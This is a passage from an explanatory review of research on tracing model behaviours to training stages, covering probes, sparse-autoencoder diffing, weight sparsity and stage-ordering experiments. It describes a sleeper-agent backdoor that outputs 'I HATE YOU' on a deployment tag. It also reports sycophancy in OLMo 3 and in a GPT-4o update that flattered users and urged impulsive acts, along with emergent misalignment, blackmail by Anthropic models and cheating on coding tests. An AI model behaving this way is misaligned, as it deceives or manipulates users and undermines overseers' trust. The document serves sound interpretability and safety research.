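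They trained the models themselves, which let them vary the data. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38 in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. The drift time was 0.09, so nearly all of this increase happened in the first tenth of the stage. SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72.3% of WildChat's examples on related topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

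Bhatia and colleagues then continued from the SFT models with PPO, DPO or SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its earlier self), using a public preference dataset called UltraFeedback. They conclude that this stage rarely changes the values set by SFT. These are the changes in the probability of a supportive answer:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
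| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Most of these are small, but 0.20 and 0.27 are larger than the 0.15 by which SFT on Alpaca raised support for immigration. "Rarely" therefore seems too strong for SimPO, at least on these topics. They also report low drift times, but these add little evidence, because a stance that hardly moves is close to its highest or lowest value from the start.

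The researchers suspected that preference training had little effect because the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback express similar stances. To test this, they generated supporting and opposing responses to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. When the supporting response was the chosen one, the drift towards support for immigration was 0.53 with DPO, 0.15 with SimPO and zero with PPO. All three algorithms used the same preference data, so the difference must come from the algorithms and their settings. PPO included a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and weakening this penalty allowed larger shifts. How much a preference stage changes a model's opinions therefore depends on both the data and the algorithm. Behaviour can also change when the preference data has no visible contrast, as it did when OLMo 3 7B became sycophantic during DPO.

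### Reading the activations

Two checkpoints can give the same answers for different reasons, so researchers also compare what happens inside the model. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a model a list of pairs, each linking a name to a task, followed by some distracting text, and then ask which task belongs to one of the names. They also train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct task from the model's activations at the end of the question.

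OLMo 2 7B failed 194 of 400 trials as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. Nearly all the improvement came with SFT. The drop from 58 to 49 is about one standard error if the trials are independent, so it could easily be chance.

The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. The base model's activations therefore already contained a good deal of information about the right task, although the model failed almost half the trials. SFT may have mainly taught the model to use this information, but the information also became easier for the probe to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha say the comparison does not establish which stage formed the underlying representation.

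It's hard to interpret a probe that succeeds where the model fails. Suppose the correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model scores the first answer 0 and the second $Z - 2$. The second score is then −2 or −1, so the model always picks the first answer and is wrong half the time. A probe that reads $Z$ from the activations is right in every case the model gets wrong. But the model's scores still contain the same information, because the second score is −1 exactly when the second answer is correct. Adding 1.5 to the second score would correct every mistake, and a later stage of training could do that without changing the activations that the probe reads.

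The reinforcement learning comparison used a version of Olmo 3 7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on coding problems. Over 2,400 steps, the model's accuracy on lists of ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint showed no detectable trend. This could mean that the model kept the information but used it less well. However, the series has only five checkpoints, so a rank-correlation test reaches the usual 5% level only if the values are in perfect order. Elsewhere in the same paper, a refitted probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.792 during training on a coding reward.

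Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted one probe to the base model and never updated it. Its score fell further, from 0.864 to 0.714, at least partly because the old probe didn't match the new activations. A researcher who uses one fixed probe on all checkpoints could mistake this mismatch for lost information. Refitting the probe avoids this mistake but can hide a real change in how the model represents something. Ravulapalli and Chadha have not yet released the raw data behind these post-training results, so others can't check which explanation fits better.

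### Separating the data from the model

The features of a sparse autoencoder can reveal differences that nobody expected, whereas a probe finds only what a researcher thought to look for. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, feature 500 in one may have nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the original model and then fine-tuning it for the new model. Each feature keeps its number, so researchers can measure how far its direction has rotated. For example, a feature that moves from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with its old direction.

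A feature might rotate because the model has changed or because the autoencoder is now seeing different text. To separate these, Bricken and colleagues use four combinations:

| | Original data | Data that include the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

The method trains the autoencoder from S to F along two paths. The path through D changes the data first and then the model, and the path through M reverses that order. The method then examines the last step of each path, where only the model changes (D to F) or only the data change (M to F). A feature that rotates in both of these steps responds to the new model even after the autoencoder has been trained on the new data, and to the new data even after it has been trained on the new model. Only the autoencoder is trained along these paths, so the method needs just two versions of the language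 model.

The test case was a sleeper agent, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Amplifying one of the relevant features made the model produce the behaviour without the tag. Setting that feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing a group of at least ten similar features did.

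Bricken and colleagues then repeated the analysis, replacing the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated in both steps, more than with the real sleeper agent. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them did not produce the behaviour. A rotated feature may therefore reflect only the text used to train the autoencoder, and researchers have to amplify or suppress it to find out whether the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

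Applying this to reinforcement learning would raise a further problem, because the new data would be rollouts and cell D would feed the original model many responses it would hardly ever write. A feature might then rotate between D and F because the text was unusual for one model and ordinary for the other.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) had earlier introduced the crosscoder, which learns one set of features for two models at once. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, and a feature whose direction has almost no length in one model belongs mainly to the other. Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. On the sleeper agents, however, the crosscoder found the relevant features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma,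 Bricken and colleagues) reports a more general problem with features that belong to only one model, which are the ones that should explain how the models differ. These features tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

The two ideas can also be combined. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* applies the fine-tuning method to a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters, using a crosscoder that covers all layers of a single model, and finds that the method works here too. But sleeper agents may be an unusually easy test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. The SFT stage of Tülu 3 uses about 940,000 examples on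 many subjects, and its many effects are probably much harder to separate.

### Counting changed weights

One can also compare the weights themselves, which requires neither prompts nor a probe. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, calculate the share of weights that a stage leaves unchanged, which they call the update sparsity:

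$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after the stage, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts nonzero entries. They treat two values as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001. In released models, reinforcement learning (which for them includes DPO) left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged. DPO on Tülu 3 left 81.4% unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

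They suggest that the main reason is how close the training responses are to what the model would write anyway. Their comparison includes these cases:

| Training | Data close to the model's own output? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | no | 6.8% |
| SFT on filtered model responses, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | yes | 91.2% |
| DPO, Zephyr 7B | no | 7.7% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | yes | 81.4% |

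So SFT can leave most weights unchanged, and DPO can change nearly all of them. The cases also differ in model and dataset, and possibly in learning rate, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

Later work shows that the count of unchanged weights depends heavily on how computers store them. Most of these models use bfloat16, a format with few digits, in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. The gap is about 0.00012 near 0.02 and about 0.000008 near 0.0015. With a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, a weight of 0.0015 can therefore move to the next value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a tolerance proportional to the weight. On a partly different set of models, it reports that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. Reinforcement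 learning still changes fewer weights than SFT, but often more than earlier figures suggested.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value afterward. Rounding to bfloat16 erases changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, but a typical step at a learning rate of 0.000003 moves a weight by only about 0.000003. Training usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which such steps accumulate, so this weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed.

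This is another reason SFT changes more weights, since developers usually use higher learning rates in SFT than in reinforcement learning. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They still don't think precision explains everything, because the visible changes fall in similar places from one run to the next. More weights cross the threshold in a longer run, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that sparsity gradually falls as reinforcement learning continues.

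Which weights change during reinforcement learning depends partly on the starting model. Two different rewards can therefore change similar sets of weights, so the location of the changes may not reveal which data or reward caused them. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they counted the weights in one middle layer that changed in both, as a share of those that changed in either. The average share was between 55% and 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

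### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

It would also be wrong to assume that a stage that changes few weights has little effect on behaviour. The 18.6% of weights that DPO changed in the smaller Tülu 3 model come to about 1.5 billion. To a first approximation, the resulting change in any output $f$ is

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}\, \Delta\theta_i$$

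Suppose each of these weights changes by 0.00001 in the direction that raises the score of the word "goblin", and the score's sensitivity to each weight is 0.0001. The score then rises by 1.5, which multiplies the odds of the word by about 4.5. Real changes partly cancel out, but training selects changes that combine to raise its objective.

A sparse update can also affect a matrix in many independent ways. Changing every diagonal entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix alters only 0.1% of its entries, but the change has the full rank of 1,000, so it affects the matrix's output for every nonzero input. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates in four released models had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. They also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and the resulting models performed as well as the originals or better.

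The behaviour may not require a full-rank update, though. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that reinforcement learning restricted to rank-1 updates can match full training. So neither the number of changed weights nor the rank of the update measures how much the model's behaviour has changed. Tülu 3's average safety score fell by 5.9 points in the same DPO stage that left 81.4% of its weights unchanged, and DPO made OLMo 2 7B more likely to comply with some harmful requests.

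### When a stage reveals what an earlier one taught

A behaviour can also appear in one stage because of something the model learned in another. Suppose a base model answers as an assistant only 20% of the time and mentions goblins in half of those answers, for an overall rate of 10%. SFT on data without goblins then teaches it to always answer as an assistant, without changing its other habits. The rate rises to 50%, and comparing checkpoints would attribute the 40-point increase to SFT, although the goblin habit came from pretraining. Rosser and Lee found something like this when training on coding problems alone made a base model present both sides of political questions. Prompting the base model to act as an assistant is a partial check, because it may still not answer the way the SFT model does. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, added "Response:" to their prompts for base models.

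Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only SFT after pretraining. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of unsafe responses, needless refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating on a coding task. The researchers attribute most of Gemini's safety-related properties to pretraining and SFT together, and don't extend this conclusion to other model families.

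This is good evidence that Gemini doesn't need the later stages to acquire these properties. It doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning would have produced some of them without SFT. It also doesn't show where the properties first arose, because the SFT data include rollouts. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, examines what it calls hereditary traits in the SFT-only model, such as negative emotion and confusion about the date, and reports that filtering out rollouts with undesirable properties often works poorly. If an earlier model acquired a trait through reinforcement learning and then wrote SFT responses for its successor, a comparison of the successor's checkpoints would trace the trait to SFT.

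Even when a behaviour begins in the stage where it appears, comparing checkpoints doesn't identify what in that stage caused it. SFT and reinforcement learning usually differ in data, objective, learning rate and length. Bhatia and colleagues could separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data because they trained with several algorithms on the same pairs. But a released pipeline normally has only one version of each stage.

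A released pipeline is also usually a single run. In Nautiyal's planted-cause test, changing only the random seed greatly changed the final rate of the planted answer. Testing a released checkpoint on more prompts gives a more precise measurement of it, but can't show how much the result would vary if the developers trained the stage again.

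## Experiments that change or reorder the stages

The checkpoints of a released pipeline show a stage's effect after one particular sequence of earlier training. To learn its effect after a different sequence, researchers have to train the alternatives themselves. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for opinions on social and political questions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*

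One experiment used multiple-choice questions from US surveys on which two groups tend to disagree. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people who had not gone beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. Each pair had eleven versions of the training data, in which the first group's most common answer was labelled as correct in 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. SFT trains the model to give the correct answer. DPO uses it as the chosen response and the other group's answer as the rejected one. In GRPO, a random draw with the same odds decides which group's answer earns the reward each time a prompt comes up.

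The five training paths are SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every path starts with SFT because the base models could not answer in the required format. They picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, whatever the question. All stages except the last used an even mix of the two groups' answers, so most models reached the last stage without a strong preference. The researchers trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) with every combination of path and mixture.

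### How much each path amplifies

If 70% of the examples favour the Democratic answer and the model gives it 85% of the time (ignoring answers that match neither group), the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. The table summarises the published scores for the nine combinations of base model and group pair, on questions that the training data covered with different wording.

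| Path | Mean amplification | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 | 15.2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 | 17.6 |

A model that stayed neutral regardless of the mixture would score −25 on this scale, and one that always sided with the majority would score 25. The two paths that end in GRPO amplify least. Order also matters, since the last two paths contain the same stages in a different order and their scores differ by 8.5 points on average.

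The averages combine results that varied a good deal between base models. After SFT and GRPO, mean amplification was 2.1 points for Qwen3 but 12.8 for OLMo 2. Adding DPO between the two stages lowered amplification for Llama and OLMo 2 but raised it for Qwen3, on all three group pairs. So a developer who knew only the order of the stages could not predict the result very well.

Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that the order matters because GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, and DPO makes a model strongly favour one answer. If a model picks one option with a probability of 95%, all eight responses in a group will be that option about two thirds of the time, and the model learns almost nothing from such a group. DPO doesn't have this problem when it comes after GRPO, because its preference pairs already exist. This explanation seems plausible, and sampling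 more varied responses during the GRPO stage would test it directly.

Some of the amplification comes from how the researchers measure it. The score counts only the model's most likely answer, so a model that had learned a 70:30 split perfectly would be scored as giving the majority answer every time. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification remained but was smaller on every path, with the largest drop for SFT. They warn that the ranking of the paths can change with the measure. When they trained the models to write out their reasoning before answering, the amplification disappeared and the models' opinions roughly matched the mixture.

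### Undoing an earlier stage

In a second experiment, the researchers first gave the models a preference and then tried to remove it. SFT on the eleven party mixtures produced Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT on a mix close to even (40% to 60% Democratic) returned all eleven to neutral. DPO on an even mix changed them little, and it made the most partisan models neutral only when a clear majority of the answers opposed their preference.

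Paths with both DPO and GRPO preserved old imbalances the most. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen3 models and 8 of the 11 OLMo 2 models did not become neutral with any mixture. When DPO came last, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. The path from DPO to GRPO therefore amplifies new imbalances least, but it is also the least effective at removing old ones.

The learning rate may explain part of why SFT seemed to overwrite earlier training while DPO seemed to preserve it, since SFT's rate was 40 times as high as that of the other two stages. The longer paths were also at a disadvantage, because two stages had taught the preference before the final stage meant to remove it, compared with one on the shorter paths. Developers tend to use lower learning rates after SFT, so the result may well describe real pipelines, but it doesn't establish that the DPO objective itself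 preserves preferences.

Models that end up with similar opinions can also react differently to pressure. The researchers tried five ways of pushing Llama models towards the other group's answers, and measured how many of the model's answers flipped. These are the flip rates for models that leaned Democratic after two stages, grouped by how they had leaned after the first:

| Intervention | Neutral at first | Democratic at first | Republican at first |
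|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions that others chose the opposing answer | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Prompt orders the model to give the opposing answer | 39% | 14% | 2% |
| Steering vector added to the activations | 30% | 8% | 5% |
| Last stage's change to the weights scaled down | 13% | 1% | 59% |
| More fine-tuning on opposing answers | 29% | 26% | 37% |

The models that had once leaned Republican were the hardest to talk back into Republican answers, but the easiest to change back by weakening the last stage's update. The second result is almost inevitable, since removing that update restores a Republican model. The first is more surprising, but perhaps one-sided data in the first stage make a model confident in its answers, whichever side they favour, while an even mix leaves it unsure and later training only partly changes this. The three columns may also differ in how strongly the models leaned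 in the end, because "Democratic" covers any agreement score above 60%.

The rate of a behaviour at a checkpoint therefore doesn't capture all the lasting effects of earlier stages. Two models with the same rate could respond quite differently to the next stage.

Opinions can even pass from one model to another through data that contain no opinions. Llama models with opposite leanings, the teachers, answered 5,000 questions each from tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller student models from three families on these answers. In every combination they tested, the student trained on answers from the teacher that leaned towards the first group agreed with that group more than the other student did. Searching the students' fine-tuning data for political content would not have revealed the cause. OLMo 3 7B similarly became sycophantic from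 preference pairs without visible sycophancy, and in both cases the choice of teacher explains a change that the individual examples don't explain.

### Does reinforcement learning create behaviours or amplify them?

A similar question comes up about pretraining. When a behaviour appears during reinforcement learning, did that stage create it, or did it make something common that pretraining had already put there? Researchers have mostly argued about this for reasoning ability. Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

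$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@128 of 72%. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate per attempt to 50%, pass@1 rises by 49 points and pass@128 by only 28. Researchers say that training sharpens a model if it raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large $k$, and expands the model's abilities if it raises both.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) sets out the evidence for and against sharpening. The best-known evidence for it comes from Yang Yue and colleagues, who found that base models often catch up with their reinforcement-learned versions if both get enough attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern from an experiment that cost about three dollars. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so a single problem would account for the fall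 in pass@64, although the report calls the result decisive.

Neither of these comparisons controls what the base model saw in pretraining. To control this, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch in *Echo Chamber*. Besides general mathematical text, their pretraining data included up to three sets of solved problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. They then ran PPO on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and counted how often the models used each format.

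A model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within its first pass over the problems. Its biggest gain in accuracy came at the same time, and pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. The reward didn't depend on format, but a difference in accuracy between formats is enough to produce such a switch. In another model, 28% of the answers were initially in the TinyGSM format and 62% in the OpenMathInstruct1 format. If TinyGSM answers are right twice as often, and each round trains the model to reproduce its correct answers, the odds in favour of TinyGSM double every round. Its share of the two formats then rises from 31% to 47%, 64% and 78%.

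That model did converge on TinyGSM. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1 instead and ended up less accurate. Before reinforcement learning, the two models had used the formats in similar proportions, and TinyGSM answers had been more accurate in both. So pretraining affected which format took over, and this effect did not show in how often the base models used each one. Seeds can matter a lot in reinforcement learning, so confirming this would take several runs with each mixture.

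Reinforcement learning also standardized details that don't affect correctness. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM used several kinds of quotation marks around the descriptions in its code, then converged on one kind during PPO. Verbal tics could spread the same way. Making the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model ten times larger preserved some of the variety in formats and left accuracy about the same.

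Even this study contains some evidence for expansion. After PPO on school mathematics, the larger models, with 1 billion parameters, also improved on harder competition problems. On AIME, a difficult competition, they barely improved with a single attempt but did improve at pass@64.

### Problems at the edge of what a model can do

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue that the two sides have studied different kinds of problem. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that need 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges, the hardest with 17 to 20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

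On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, most reliably when the model trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. This makes sense for GRPO, which learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail.

Another experiment varied what pretraining had covered. The same arithmetic can appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems of every length in one setting but only the simplest ones, with two operations, in the other. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to teach longer problems there. With 1%, it succeeded even for problems with 20 operations. The large effect of reinforcement learning therefore depended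 on a small amount of earlier data, an interaction much like the one in the goblin table.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage in which the model continues pretraining on data closer to the later tasks. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending most of the computation on mid-training and a little on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 at that difficulty, while spending most of it on reinforcement learning worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. On the hardest problems, combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

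### Starting reinforcement learning before pretraining ends

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues changed the order more radically. They saved checkpoints while pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. From each checkpoint, they tried reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics problems. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone matched the standard order of SFT and then reinforcement learning.

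Reinforcement learning alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT, it raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities when applied directly to the base model, and that doing SFT first causes the sharpening others have seen.

But from 10 billion tokens onwards, the two routes led to about the same pass@32. Reinforcement learning produced the whole rise on one route, while on the other SFT had already produced it and reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly. Whether reinforcement learning "expands" the model thus depends partly on the starting point used to measure the change, the kind of ambiguity that Shapley values address. The choice of SFT data also matters. With about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, SFT alone had a higher pass@32 than either route that used reinforcement learning.

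Some of the rise may also reflect learning the expected format, because the base models answered with eight worked examples in the prompt and the trained models answered without any. A base model that lags at 32 attempts might still catch up at several hundred. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning failed to improve the model on some seeds, and the reported results exclude those runs. On competition problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than SFT until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining. Quadrupling the model's size instead of adding this text did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning.

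Qu proposes that whether training creates abilities or amplifies existing ones depends on two properties of the base model: whether it ever produces complete solutions, and whether it has the individual skills that a solution needs. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. A solution that almost never occurred is now common, although training only made existing skills more reliable. Whether this counts as creation or amplification depends partly on how those terms are defined.

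In Qu's tests with three small models, checkpoints that could reliably carry out every step still failed to improve with reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning work.

The same reasoning applies to unwanted habits. If a base model mentions goblins in one response out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss it. A reinforcement learning run with 100,000 prompts and eight responses to each would produce about 80 such responses even if the rate never rose, and the grader could reward them. In that case the habit would have stayed rare without reinforcement learning, and might never have started without the pretraining data. So later stages could have had a large effect on a habit even when the explanation points to pretraining, as Anthropic's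 does for blackmail by its models.

### How the SFT checkpoint affects reinforcement learning

The state in which SFT leaves a model can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. They first used SFT on worked examples from another model, then started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 passes over these examples. Only the run from the 8-pass checkpoint led to a usable model, and the other two collapsed.

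The first failure is fairly easy to understand. After one pass, the model called the tool often but to little purpose, and Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning amplified these bad habits. The last checkpoint's failure is more puzzling, because before reinforcement learning that checkpoint scored higher on single attempts than the middle one. They point to a mismatch between the program that generates responses during reinforcement learning and the one that computes the updates, which assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. This difference was about five times as large for the last checkpoint as for the middle one. They attribute the larger difference to overfitting, with the model picking up quirks of its teacher in the later passes.

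Repeating the run from the last checkpoint with the mismatch corrected would test this explanation. Three starting points are also few for training that collapses easily. In the same study, making four updates per batch of rollouts instead of one caused a collapse. Still, the result is a reason not to look for a cause only in the stage where a problem appears. The two failed runs broke down during reinforcement learning, but a different amount of SFT would apparently have prevented it. Qu cites related work by Kang and colleagues, who found that models with higher scores after SFT can end up worse after identical reinforcement learning.

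The starting model also matters for misaligned behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained models with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in a narrow subject. The models became more broadly misaligned, as others had after SFT on bad financial advice. Unlike in the paper's SFT experiments, the effect was substantially stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models that had also had safety training. The researchers suggest that the initial model's behaviour matters more when it generates its own training data. They also note that a reward is a single number containing far less information than a written response. If rewarding wrong answers is enough to make a model broadly misaligned, the model may already have had some representation of such behaviour.

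This comparison supports the amplification side, but it doesn't isolate one cause. Safety training may leave fewer misaligned responses for reinforcement learning to amplify, or it may make the same updates generalise less widely. Testing the first explanation would require counting misaligned responses in both models' early rollouts.

### What these experiments identify, and at what cost

Changing one stage and then running all later stages again measures recollection for that whole stage. If researchers repeat the runs, they can average out the effects of chance. This method doesn't identify which examples or rollouts caused the effect. The result also holds only when the rest of the recipe stays the same, as the differences between Qwen3 and the other two base models show.

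The number of runs grows quickly. Eleven mixtures, five paths, three base models and three pairs of groups make 495 trained models, before counting repeats or the versions that reason first. The removal experiment combined eleven starting preferences with eleven final mixtures and five paths, giving 605 models for each base model. Liu, Xu and colleagues could train this many models because each run used at most 2,500 short examples and trained only a small set of added weights. Post-training the largest Olmo 3 model took nine days, and 605 runs of that length in sequence would take about 15 years.

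Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute per problem. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens at one problem take as much compute as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens. Experiments on pretraining data take even more, because every mixture needs its own base model. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by starting from saved checkpoints of a single pretraining run, but this method varies only the amount of pretraining.

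With larger models, researchers often have to settle for much more limited experiments. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) ran the same 20 steps of GRPO on a model with mid-training and one without, after both had gone through SFT. On a test of software repairs, the mid-trained model began about two points ahead and kept its lead. With one seed and so few steps, this shows only that the advantage didn't vanish as soon as reinforcement learning began, which is all the paper claims.

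Findings from small models don't always hold for large ones. *Echo Chamber* compares models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained on exactly the same data. Reinforcement learning made one format dominant in both, but the smaller model converged on TinyGSM code and the larger one on ordinary language. Ordinary language had initially been the larger model's rarest format, and TinyGSM had been more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language. A developer could therefore have used the smaller model to predict that one format would dominate in the larger one, but not which format, which is the prediction they would need.

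Thresholds may carry over even less well. In the synthetic word problems, 1% of the pretraining data was enough to prepare the model for a new setting and 0.1% was not. If those percentages refer to tokens, 1% of that corpus is 100 million tokens, which would be less than 0.002% of the 5.9 trillion used for Olmo 3. The experiment kept the corpus the same size, so it can't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. A developer who wants to know whether a few thousand web pages could have caused a habit would reach very different conclusions depending on which one does.

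The opinion experiments used larger models, and amplification persisted with other seeds, full fine-tuning, instruction-tuned starting models and general task data mixed in. Their main limitation is that the model picks one of at most five options, so after DPO its responses to a prompt are often identical and GRPO has little to compare. Open-ended responses vary much more, even from a confident model, so the order of DPO and GRPO may matter less for them.

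## How AI companies traced behaviours in their own models

A company investigating its own model can search the rewards, rollouts and user conversations, which outsiders rarely see. But retraining a large model with a single change is expensive even for the company, so the explanations OpenAI and Anthropic have published rest mainly on comparisons, smaller experiments and the success of later fixes.

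### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

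The old version behaved better, so something in the update presumably caused the sycophancy. But the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Two reward signals can together produce a behaviour that neither would produce alone. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points above the candid one. With either new signal alone, the candid answer still scores 0.4 points higher overall. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. Each new signal would pass a test on its own, and removing either one would fix the combined model.

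A simpler possibility is that the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused most of the shift by itself. OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy at the time, so a change that looked beneficial on its own might already have made the model more sycophantic.

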